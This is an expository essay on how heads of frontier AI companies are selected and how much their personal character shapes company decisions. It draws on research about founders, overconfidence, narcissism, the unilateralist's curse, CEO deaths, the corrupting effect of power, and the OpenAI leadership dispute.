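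Those figures make founders seem more distinctive than they are. The researchers took the employees from occupations that produce almost no founders, such as cashiers and zoologists, so the model's accuracy may partly reflect differences between technology executives and people in those jobs. Founders are also rare, and if one person in 100 were a founder and the model were as accurate across the whole population as it was in the study, only about 6% of the people it labelled as founders would be founders.

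McCarthy and colleagues then looked at 21,187 start-ups, of which 3,442 had succeeded, meaning they had listed their shares, bought another company or been bought. Companies with three or more founders were more than twice as likely to succeed as those with one, and companies whose founders had certain mixtures of personalities did particularly well. But a promising idea may also attract more co-founders, so the extra founders may not be the reason these companies succeeded. People who have just sold a company may also write differently on Twitter from people who have just closed one, which could affect the personality findings.

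*Development and validation of a domain-specific scale of founder characteristics* (2026) reports differences of at least 0.83 standard deviations between successful founders and corporate managers, much larger than the 0.2 to 0.5 typically found in earlier research on broad personality traits and business success. But the researchers built their questionnaire partly from successful founders' own stories, so successful founders would be expected to score well on it. None of these studies measured whether founders were careful with other people's safety.

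### Why promotion can favour overconfidence

An organisation can end up with overconfident leaders even if nobody in it values overconfidence. Goel and Thakor (2008) show this in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, using a model in which managers compete for promotion and the board picks the one whose results seem best. Overconfident managers underestimate risk and so take more of it. This makes both very good and very bad results more likely, so the manager with the best results is more likely to be an overconfident one.

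Suppose ten managers are equally able. Nine choose projects whose results have a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth, who is overconfident, chooses one with the same average result but a standard deviation of 2. The overconfident manager has about a 24% chance of finishing first, compared with 10% if all ten took the same risk. That manager is just as likely to finish last, but a board looking for a new chief executive has no reason to consider the worst performers.

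In Goel and Thakor's model, some overconfidence is good for shareholders, because a cautious chief executive would otherwise turn down risky projects that are worth pursuing. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and the board dismisses leaders who are extremely overconfident or extremely timid. Overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information, because they are already sure of the answer. They may therefore spend too little on safety evaluations, which provide information about a model.

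Some evidence suggests that confident leaders also innovate more. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low, 2012) found that between 1993 and 2003, companies with overconfident chief executives took on riskier projects and obtained more patents, even compared with companies that spent the same on research. An earlier version of the paper reports that these companies had more volatile share prices but no lower sales or profitability. The advantage in innovation appeared only in innovative industries. Investors in a field like AI may therefore have good reason to back confident founders, whatever the effects on people outside the company.

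Researchers usually measure overconfidence indirectly, by looking for chief executives who hold on to valuable stock options they could have cashed in. Someone with so much wealth in one company would normally want to spread the risk. But *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina, 2021) compared this measure with detailed personality assessments and found that it also picked out people of lower ability. An executive who keeps options may be too optimistic about the company or may manage money badly. The measure would be even harder to interpret for founders, who often keep their shares to keep their votes.

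### Do people with psychopathic traits rise to the top?

Landay, Harms and Credé combined the results of 92 studies of psychopathic tendencies and leadership in *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019). People with more of these tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders. Popular articles often suggest that psychopaths are common among chief executives, but Credé told Medical Xpress (2018) that there was "simply no evidence" that they fill every executive suite.

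A weak correlation between a trait and rising to leadership is little help in predicting whether a particular person will rise. If the correlation is 0.1, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, a person with more of the trait than average has about a 53% chance of rising further than average.

One might object that running a frontier AI company is much more unusual than being a manager, and that a weak tendency could become important at such an extreme. With the same correlation, people who rose further than all but one in a million would average about half a standard deviation more of the trait than the general population. About 3% of them would be among the 1% of people with the most of it. That is three times the normal share, but it also means that 97% of them would not be. (This calculation assumes that the relationship keeps the same form at the extreme, which nobody has tested.)

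Landay and Harms were still worried. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wrote that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders. Women who behave in stereotypically male ways tend to be penalised for it.

*Narcissism and Leadership*, another review that combined earlier studies, similarly found that narcissistic people were more likely to become leaders but were no better or worse at leading. They seemed to become leaders more often because they tend to be outgoing. A board that likes outgoing candidates could therefore choose more narcissists than it intended. Neither review is evidence that any particular AI leader is a narcissist or a psychopath.

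### How good intentions can still select the wrong person

The first stage, wanting to build the technology, can produce a bias even if everyone involved is honest, sensible and unselfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain how in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider cases where several people could each do something that affects everyone, and each acts only if they think it would be good for the world. Since one person is enough to make it happen, whoever makes the most favourable estimate effectively decides.

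Suppose that building a certain technology has a true value of −1, so the world would be better off without it. Twenty people independently estimate its value, and their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person builds it only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, so there is about a 97% chance that at least one of them judges the technology worth building.

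On average, the most optimistic of the 20 thinks it is worth about +0.9. An observer who met only this person would find them sincere, and they may have thought hard about the dangers, but their estimate is badly wrong. The other 19 might be no wiser in general and just didn't happen to make the largest error in this direction.

The result changes a lot if the 20 people average their estimates before deciding. Most of the errors cancel out, and the standard deviation of the average is 1/√20, or about 0.22.

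| True value of building | Chance that one person approves | Chance that at least one of 20 approves | Chance that the average of 20 estimates is favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| −1 | 16% | 97% | Almost 0% |
| −0.2 | 42% | Almost 100% | 19% |
| +1 | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If the project's true value is positive, the same independence is useful. A single person would wrongly reject a project worth +1 about 16% of the time, but with 20 people, at least one will almost certainly go ahead. The curse is therefore an argument against building only if there is already some reason to think building may be harmful.

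People can also share information without averaging it. If all 20 relied on the same report and made the same error, they would all build or all hold back, and the chance that at least one builds would return to 16%. If half the variance in each person's error were common to all of them, that chance would be about 65%. The second case is probably closer to the situation in AI, where Altman, Musk, Sutskever and Dario Amodei worked on the same project between 2016 and 2018 and heard many of the same arguments.

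Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become more cautious. Each person can ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour, and require a more favourable estimate before acting. In one version of their model, each person should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. The group could also vote.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't carry out a project only because they decided earlier that it was a bad idea and never developed the ability. If only those able to act can vote on the project, the people who doubt it most have already excluded themselves. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would have this problem because they would be an agreement among AI companies, so most of the people deciding how far AI should go would have chosen to build it.

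The paper also describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat faced such a decision. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He still considered the bomb dangerous, but he believed someone worse would build it first. The colleagues he told went on to start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

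Critics think the unilateralist's curse could be used to discourage people who ought to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be better remembered than unsuccessful ones, but add that a tendency to act alone could help a society that is otherwise too obedient.

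The model also leaves out how expensive AI is. Nobody can build a frontier AI system alone, so a founder's optimism has no effect until investors and researchers agree. This does constrain founders, but less than it appears to, because they need to convince only the few most enthusiastic investors, who may have made the same error.

### The struggle for control of OpenAI

The early stages of selection usually leave few public records. OpenAI is an exception because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against the company made many of its founders' private emails public as court exhibits. OpenAI published others in its own defence. Both sides chose documents that helped their case, so the emails are good evidence of what people wrote on certain days but weaker evidence of what happened in between.

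In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Rotblat reasoned similarly in 1939. Altman's email also shows how the first stage can select people who take the dangers seriously, as long as they believe that holding back would achieve nothing.

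The founders next had to raise money. Before OpenAI's launch that December, they considered announcing $100 million in funding. Musk suggested $1 billion instead, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. According to OpenAI, he eventually gave less than $45 million. The announcement helped a new nonprofit look like a serious rival, and founders who can do that have an advantage at this stage.

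By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete, and they began to discuss a commercial company. They then had to decide who would run it. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the board and to be chief executive. In one email, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew.

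On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He told Musk that the plan would let him become a dictator over advanced AI if he chose to, and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid such a dictatorship. He asked Altman why the chief executive title mattered so much to him and whether AI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered that he had "had enough" and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman said he still supported the nonprofit. Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, wrote in a message that Altman had also lost trust in Brockman and Sutskever and found what they said inconsistent.

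Early in 2018, Musk endorsed a plan to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, as the only realistic way to compete with Google. The other founders refused, and he left the board in February. OpenAI attributed his departure to a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. That December, he told the remaining founders that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI mattering next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." Altman became chief executive in 2019.

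Musk seems to have wanted control of OpenAI at least as much as Altman did, so the emails don't support the conclusion that the job went to the person who wanted it most. Musk failed to get control partly because two colleagues objected. Altman was persistent and kept enough allies, although those same allies had just questioned his motives in writing. The dispute also led to the departure of Musk, the founder most pessimistic about OpenAI's chances, which left a more confident group in charge. He was pessimistic about OpenAI rather than about building AI, and he founded xAI in 2023.

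The exhibits show that a conflict rather than an orderly search decided who would lead OpenAI. No independent board compared candidates, and the matter was settled when Musk stopped funding OpenAI and left. The exhibits can't show whether this outcome made OpenAI more or less careful, because nobody can observe the company Musk would have run. Altman survived a second conflict in 2023, when a board dismissed him and soon reversed its decision.

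### Leaving to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei left his job as OpenAI's vice president of research at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with six former colleagues in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that continuing to argue with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own.

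A departure like this changes the mix of views at both companies. The people most dissatisfied with how OpenAI handled safety and leadership were the most likely to leave, so those who stayed probably agreed with Altman more than the full staff had. Lazear found a milder version of this effect at Safelite, a window-fitting company, where a change in pay affected which workers stayed. Anthropic's seven founders chose one another partly for their shared views. Those views may help explain how they have kept almost equal stakes for more than five years, but could also make them slow to notice a mistake they all share.

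Anthropic's founders then needed money to build frontier models. When OpenAI announced Amodei's departure in December 2020, it wrote that he and his colleagues expected their new project to focus less on products and more on research. Six years later, Anthropic sells some of the most widely used models and has listed its shares. The founders' early plans may have been sincere, but a company that kept to them could hardly have paid for frontier models, so its leaders would not be in the group that people now study.

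For this reason, the founders' concern about safety in 2020 is only partial evidence about how Anthropic behaves now. They went through one round of selection that favoured caution, since they gave up senior jobs at least partly over how AI should be developed, and then through others that favoured growth.

### Later departures and the appointment at Google

Other senior people have also left OpenAI to start their own companies. Sutskever left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Murati left that September and founded Thinking Machines Lab. According to Nolan, Jeff Dean left Google with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop in August 2026, with Alphabet as an investor and supplier of computing power.

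These departures make it easier for a dissatisfied researcher to start a new company than to win an argument inside the old one. They leave the existing leader under less pressure, because the strongest critics are no longer there to organise opposition. They can also add another competitor, which raises the risk in most versions of the race model, even if the newcomer intends to be careful.

Some people leave to join another company rather than to lead one. Nolan also reports that Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Companies need investors to pay for computers and talented researchers to use them well, so a leader whom such researchers want to work for has an advantage at almost every stage.

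Koray Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, didn't have to persuade investors or outlast co-founders, because Google already had the money and his superiors appointed him. Promotion from within is normal. In Kaplan and Sorensen's sample, companies hired or kept 82% of the internal candidates whose results were known, compared with 43% of the outsiders, although many of the insiders already held the job. Internal promotion probably favours people with a long technical record whom senior managers trust, and gives less of an advantage to those who can quickly win over an investor.

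But Google DeepMind had a founder in charge until August 2026, so Kavukcuoglu inherited a company that had already been through the earlier stages. It is also unclear why Hassabis stepped back. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes two competing explanations. Google may have wanted someone who would release models faster, in which case it selected for speed. Or Hassabis may mainly have wanted more time for science, as he and the company said, and Kavukcuoglu may simply have been the obvious successor. Outsiders can't tell which is right without knowing who else Google considered and what it asked them.

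### The people who are missing

All of these cases concern people who got far enough for others to write about them, which makes it hard to say what helped them. Suppose 100 people tried to found AI companies and three succeeded, two of them bold and one cautious. If the 100 were evenly split between bold and cautious, 4% of the bold founders succeeded, compared with 2% of the cautious ones, so boldness seems to have helped. If 80 of the 100 were bold, 2.5% of the bold founders succeeded, compared with 5% of the cautious ones, so boldness seems to have hurt.

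Failed start-ups are less likely to appear in the database that McCarthy and colleagues used, and may delete their profiles. Records of people who never tried to start a frontier AI company are even thinner. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, led research on AI safety at OpenAI and left at about the same time as Anthropic's founders. He started a small nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, instead of a company that would build frontier models. His choice suggests that people with similar concerns and opportunities could disagree about whether to build such models. But he is well known for other reasons, and dozens of people may have made the same choice without anyone recording it.

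The Swedish study avoided this problem because the army had tested almost every young man before anyone knew who would succeed. Researchers could attempt something similar for AI, starting with everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in 2014, before OpenAI existed. They could collect what each person had said by then about the technology's risks and prospects, and see who later founded a company, joined one or did neither. If the future founders had been no more optimistic than their colleagues, that would count against the idea that the first stage selects optimists. Statements people make after becoming the head of an AI company can't settle the question, because the job may have changed what they believe or are willing to say.

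## How much depends on who the leader is?

If selection and the rewards of the job fully explained how AI leaders behave, anyone else who reached the same post would have made much the same decisions. Researchers can't rerun a company's history with a different person in charge, so they have looked for the individual's influence by studying what happens when executives change jobs, fall ill or die.

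### Executives who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly over 500 senior executives who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. The data ran from 1969 to 1999 and covered about 600 companies. For each decision, such as how much a company borrowed in a given year, they estimated

company's usual level + effect of the year + effect of measured conditions + executive's personal effect

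and counted whatever was left as unexplained. In their sense, an executive has a "style" if the personal effect persists from one employer to the next.

| Decision or result | Variation explained without the executives | Variation explained with them | Carried over to the next company | Same test on the years before the executive arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 91% | 96% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
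| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| Research spending | 78% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Borrowing | 39% | 41% | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% | 0.31 | 0.02 |

The 0.49 for acquisitions means that if an executive's first company made one more acquisition a year than expected, the second tended to make about half an extra one. The values near zero in the last column suggest that companies changed after the executive arrived, not before. But Bertrand and Schoar warned that companies don't hire executives at random, so they did not claim to have measured executives' causal effect.

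The capital spending figures are a reason for caution. Accounting for who the executives were explains more than half of the remaining variation, but almost none of the effect carried over when they moved to another company. Companies have good and bad runs that last for years, so an executive who happens to be there for five lean years will seem to have a frugal style.

In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to repeat the study and got generally weaker results. They then changed the data by assigning executives at random to companies where they had never worked. The invented careers explained company policies about as well as the real ones did, so the statistical method may account for much of the apparent effect of individual executives.

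### Executives who die or fall ill

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that companies' policies shifted no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the company's decisions. If each chief executive had a personal style, the shifts should have been larger than usual, in one direction or another. An earlier draft, whose summary Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. It reported no significant unusual change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability after deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements.

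Policies did change a lot after other kinds of departure, and they changed more when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. This helps explain why the two designs give different results. Suppose a board decides to expand by buying rivals and hires someone who has done that elsewhere. In Bertrand and Schoar's data, this looks like an executive taking a personal style to a new company. But if that person had been unavailable, the board would have hired someone else who favored acquisitions. When a chief executive dies, by contrast, the board usually has no new strategy in mind and looks for someone who will continue the old one.

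The result after deaths comes from comparing a leader with the successor the board picks, so it doesn't mean that any competent person would run a company the same way. For an AI company, it suggests that a new leader would change little if the board still wanted the same things.

*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2023) found larger effects by examining the spread of share-price changes as well as the average. It studied 449 deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1980 and 2012, including 152 sudden ones. In the four trading days around the news of a sudden death, the company's shares fell by only about 1% on average, which could be chance. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. In an ordinary period of the same length, the equivalent figures were about 6% in each direction.

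Profitability followed a similar pattern, with almost no average change but an unusually wide spread. Investors also seemed to know which leaders were good. Companies whose shares reacted worst to the death later failed more often than similar companies, and those whose shares reacted best failed less often. The spread in profitability was not unusual after deaths that followed an illness. Fee and colleagues had combined both kinds of death, which may partly explain why they found so little.

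The differences were largest for founders. Shares fell by 5.9% on average when a founder under 59 died suddenly and rose by 7% when the founder was over 65. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad founders. All four founders who run frontier AI companies are under 59. But the typical company in this sample was small, with assets of $92 million, and share price changes measure a leader's value to investors, not how careful the leader is.

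In *What death can tell*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2014) used 149 sudden deaths of senior executives to estimate how much executives differ in the value they contribute. They put the standard deviation at no more than 5.6% of a company's value.

### What happens when the boss is in hospital

When a leader dies, much else often changes too. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) uses hospital stays as a milder natural experiment, since the CEO can't work for a while but keeps the job. It matches Danish hospital records with the accounts of 12,753 companies, mostly small and medium-sized, from 1996 to 2012.

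A leader's ten-day hospital stay reduced their company's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Investment and growth also fell. A short hospital stay can mean a long absence from work. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who weren't admitted.

Poor company performance might put a chief executive in hospital, rather than the hospital stay harming performance. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress, and then only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would delay treatment until a quiet month. The results were similar. When other senior managers went to hospital, the effect was about half as large.

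The effect was larger for younger and highly educated chief executives, in fast-growing companies, in industries with highly educated staff, and where power was concentrated, as in family firms and companies without a board. Most of these descriptions fit the frontier AI companies, but these companies are thousands of times larger than a typical Danish firm and have many more people who can stand in for an absent leader.

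A fall in profits while a chief executive is absent is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, but it doesn't show how differently someone else would have behaved in the job. A hospital loses money if its only surgeon is ill, even if any other surgeon would have done the same operations.

### Does power change the person who holds it?

The job may also partly shape a leader's character. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed that power brings more rewards and freedom, which makes people pay attention to what they could gain and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats and punishments, so they pay more attention to danger and to what others want. If the theory is right, a cautious person could become less cautious after taking charge.

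Corrupt people may also seek power, so the existence of corrupt leaders doesn't show that the job corrupted them. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, avoided this selection effect by assigning power at random. In their first experiment, with 478 Swiss business students, 162 became leaders and divided real money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50, which left the follower with 60 fewer. Some leaders could also take an extra 150, which left the follower with 180 fewer. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the followers' expense.

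| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The position clearly changed how people behaved, but it may not have changed their character. The fourth option was three times as profitable as the other selfish one. It also made two of the four choices selfish, so even someone choosing at random would take extra money 50% of the time instead of 33%. With three followers, the leader's usual gain of 50 points took only 20 points from each of them. Some of what the researchers call corruption by power may therefore be an ordinary response to larger temptations and to harm spread across more people, both of which the chief executive of an AI company also faces.

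In a second experiment, participants first voted on what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told every leader this result. Students who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but gaining power still affected them. Selfish choices were most common among leaders who had both more power and high testosterone, so both the person and the position mattered. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a later experiment with 206 people, half of whom learned that they would be the "boss" of a group task and control its rewards.

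Much other research on power is weaker because participants only imagined or remembered having it. Bendahan and colleagues point out that such participants may guess what the researcher expects. Some well-known results have also failed to replicate. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported a study of 42 people who briefly held either expansive or cramped poses. The two groups differed afterwards in their hormones and their willingness to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with 200 people. Those in expansive poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their choices did not change. This is stronger evidence against using posture as a substitute for power than against experiments with real money. The effects of real power also vary, and Sturm and Antonakis note in *Interpersonal Power* (2015) that they are not always negative.

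### Blaming the person for the position

In 1977 the psychologist Lee Ross named the "fundamental attribution error", people's tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their situation. That year, he and two colleagues ran a quiz in which they randomly assigned people to be questioners or contestants. The questioners wrote difficult questions about things they happened to know, and the contestants got many of them wrong. The contestants then rated the questioners as more knowledgeable than themselves, although they had seen the roles assigned at random.

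Observers of AI companies make a similar mistake if they conclude from an early release that the leader is reckless, without considering what a rival or an investor was doing that week. They can also err in the leader's favour, by treating a delay that did the company no harm as a sign of conscience.

Some psychologists went further and doubted whether character predicts much at all. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that measures of personality rarely had a correlation above about 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. Seymour Epstein and others replied that one act is a poor measure of anyone, and that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many occasions. If the correlation between any two acts is *r*, the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of *n* acts is

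*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

When *r* is 0.2, one act predicts the next one poorly, but the average of 20 acts correlates at 0.83 with the average of another 20. A single act correlates at only 0.41 with the average of 20 others, so one scandal or one brave decision is a weak guide to a leader's general conduct.

Averaging the 20 acts is not enough, because they must also come from different situations. If a leader makes 20 hasty releases in the same job, with the same rivals and rewards, the job could explain the pattern. The pattern is better evidence about the leader if other people under the same pressure acted differently, or if the leader acted similarly in very different positions.

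Character should also matter more where fewer people can interfere. Psychologists call a situation "weak" if it places few constraints on what a person does. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who can replace their directors, are in weaker situations than Koray Kavukcuoglu, whose superior can dismiss him.

### Different leaders under similar pressure

Sam Altman owns no direct shares in OpenAI, while Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic was worth about $20 billion when the company listed. Their boards are different, and Amodei left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI. Yet both companies rewrote their safety rules to take account of less careful rivals, which suggests that competition matters more than the differences between the two men. However, Altman and Amodei spent years at the same organisation, so the companies may have made similar changes because their leaders think alike.

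The leaders' character doesn't easily explain the details either. Anthropic made the larger change, even though its founders had left OpenAI partly over such questions. But Anthropic's original promise had been unusually demanding, so it had more to give up.

The same companies, under three very different leaders, have also accepted some delays. Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from wide release, Google limited an early version of Gemini 4 to selected users, and OpenAI paused training of its strongest models for eleven days. The models, dangers and costs differed, so nobody can rank the leaders by comparing these decisions.

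Bertrand and Schoar's method can't answer this question for an executive who never changes companies, because it can't separate the executive's effect from the company's. Suppose Anthropic tests its models for two weeks longer than an average rival would. Amodei may account for both extra weeks, or the company may be inclined to test for three weeks longer and Amodei may shorten that by one. The method can't distinguish these cases because the total is the same. Musk runs more than one company, but he has great power in each of them, so comparing them can't separate the effect of his personality from the effect of his position.

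Five leaders are also far too few for the usual statistical tests. A researcher would need about 64 founders and 64 appointed managers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two groups.

The differences between AI leaders may still be large. Dessein and Santos (2021), in *Managerial Style and Attention*, argue in a theoretical model that limits on managers' attention magnify their differences in complex environments and shrink them in simpler ones. A leader who knows slightly more about safety research than about sales would spend more time on that research, and the company may behave very differently from one whose leader started with slightly more interest in sales.

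### Founders choose some of their own constraints

Most studies of executives take the company's structure as given, but a founder may have designed it. Altman, Musk and their colleagues set up OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, which is why a board that didn't answer to shareholders could dismiss Altman in 2023. Anthropic's founders created the trust that now elects most of the company's board, and later gave themselves a controlling vote on other matters. Zuckerberg has kept shares that let him outvote everyone else at Meta.

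A founder's early preferences can therefore look like outside pressures years later. How much difference a replacement would make also depends on when it happens. Someone who took Amodei's place in December 2026 would have faced the same rivals, suppliers and trustees, and might have done much the same. But there might have been no trust, or no company at the frontier, if someone else had been in his place in 2021. Investors and lawyers also helped shape these structures, so the founders' characters don't fully explain them.

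For the same reason, even a sudden change of leader would be hard to interpret. If Zuckerberg gave his job to a manager but kept his shares, he could dismiss the manager at any time. If Meta then became more cautious, it might be because the new leader was a more careful person, or because the new leader, unlike Zuckerberg, could be dismissed.

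## Can an executive's character be measured from outside?

Researchers could more easily separate a leader's character from the pressures of the job if they could measure character directly, for example with a personality test. But the heads of large companies rarely agree to take one, so researchers look for signs of personality in things that executives leave behind, such as photographs, transcripts and court records.

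### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer, and valid if it captures the trait it is meant to capture. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) found that language models' personality ratings were reliable but not valid. They had the models rate 555 American adults from interviews, and compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to a short questionnaire. When they ran one model three times, its ratings of conscientiousness agreed perfectly. But no model's ratings of conscientiousness had a correlation above 0.25 with the participants' answers, and the correlations for the other four traits were lower. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) describes a correlation above 0.5 as strong evidence that a measure captures a trait.

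Poor reliability also makes a measure look less valid, because random errors hide a real connection. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, each between 0 and 1, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

so two traits with a true correlation of 0.8 will seem to have one of only 0.4 if each measure has a reliability of 0.5.

### Photographs, pay gaps and signatures

Researchers trying to measure executives' traits from a distance have most often studied narcissism. Outside medicine, it means a mix of self-importance, entitlement and a wish for admiration that everyone has to some degree. In *It's all about me*, Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007) scored 111 chief executives who led computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. Chief executives scored higher if they had a prominent photograph in the annual report, appeared often in press releases,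 used words like "I" and "me" heavily in interviews, and were paid far more than the next-highest-paid executive. The top rating for photographs went to a picture of the chief executive alone that filled more than half a page.

Companies whose leaders scored high changed strategy more often and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results also fluctuated more, but on average were no better or worse than those of other companies.

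Researchers have since linked such scores to many other outcomes. *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, a 2024 review by Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, lists higher research spending, more radical new products and more crises over harmful products. The evidence on dishonesty conflicts. In 2013, Rijsenbilt and Commandeur linked narcissism in chief executives to fraud, but in 2023, Donker, Nofsinger and Shank linked it to less corporate misconduct.

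Some researchers instead use the size of an executive's signature to measure narcissism. According to InnovationMap, this method doesn't require people to answer questions about themselves, and they are unlikely to know that ego can affect how they sign. Companies whose chief executives had larger signatures tended to spend more on research and acquisitions and to be less profitable. Junge and colleagues report that narcissism among chief financial officers was associated with weaker financial controls and a higher chance that the company would have to correct its accounts.

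An article from emlyon business school argues that many indirect measures of this kind correlate strongly with established personality tests. Some evidence supports this. Five financial analysts rated 39 of the original 111 chief executives for narcissism, and their ratings correlated at 0.82 with the index. But the analysts hadn't given the executives personality tests either, and the same photographs and press releases may have shaped their impressions.

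The index did much worse when compared with an actual personality test. In an online simulation, 601 people played a chief executive and chose their own photograph, pay and press releases, then took the standard questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. The correlation between their index and questionnaire scores was 0.26. At that level, a person who scores above average on the index would have only about a 58% chance of scoring above average on the questionnaire. Among 97 real managing directors and chief executives in Germany, the correlation was 0.15, which could be due to chance.

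Part of the problem was that the index was unreliable. In the online simulation, people who chose a large photograph were hardly more likely to choose high pay, and the index's reliability was only 0.17, compared with 0.91 for the questionnaire. The formula above implies a true correlation of about 0.66, so the index may be a very noisy measure of narcissism rather than a measure of something else. That could be good enough for a study of a thousand executives, where the noise averages out, but not for judging a single executive. A simulation may also add noise, because nobody actually receives the pay or appears in the photograph.

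In the simulation, people also gave themselves more prominence after learning that their company had had a good year. Success may therefore raise a leader's score, and some of the links between narcissism and bold strategy could reflect the strategy's effect on the score.

The pay gap is an especially poor measure for founders. Dario Amodei receives the same pay as his co-founders and Mark Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1, so both would look very modest, while Elon Musk's share awards would greatly raise his score. These differences reflect how each founder holds his wealth and control, and would exist whatever his personality.

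### Can anyone hear a lie?

People are only slightly better than guessing at telling whether someone is lying, though viewers of an interview with an executive often feel they can tell whether the executive is honest. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined research in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

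Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by the same two researchers, in which experienced judges did no better than beginners. The best individual score was about 75%, but with so many people taking part, luck alone would have produced a score that high.

People probably fail to detect lies mainly because liars and honest people behave almost alike. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, compared the signs people rely on with the signs that accompany lying. People were much more likely to judge speakers as liars if they seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59), which penalises honest speakers who are nervous or clumsy and favours smooth ones. Founders tend to be unusually charismatic, so audiences may be particularly bad at judging their honesty.

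Software can count words that a listener would miss. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012) analysed what chief executives said on 17,150 calls with investors between 2003 and 2007, and what chief financial officers said on 16,032. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to correct that quarter's accounts and the correction looked serious. They built a statistical model from 19 features of the language and tested it on calls that had not been used to build it.

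Given a random pair of calls, one deceptive and one truthful, the model scored the deceptive call higher 57% to 63% of the time for chief executives and 58% to 67% of the time for chief financial officers, depending on how strictly the researchers defined deception. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model did at least as well as models that used the companies' financial figures.

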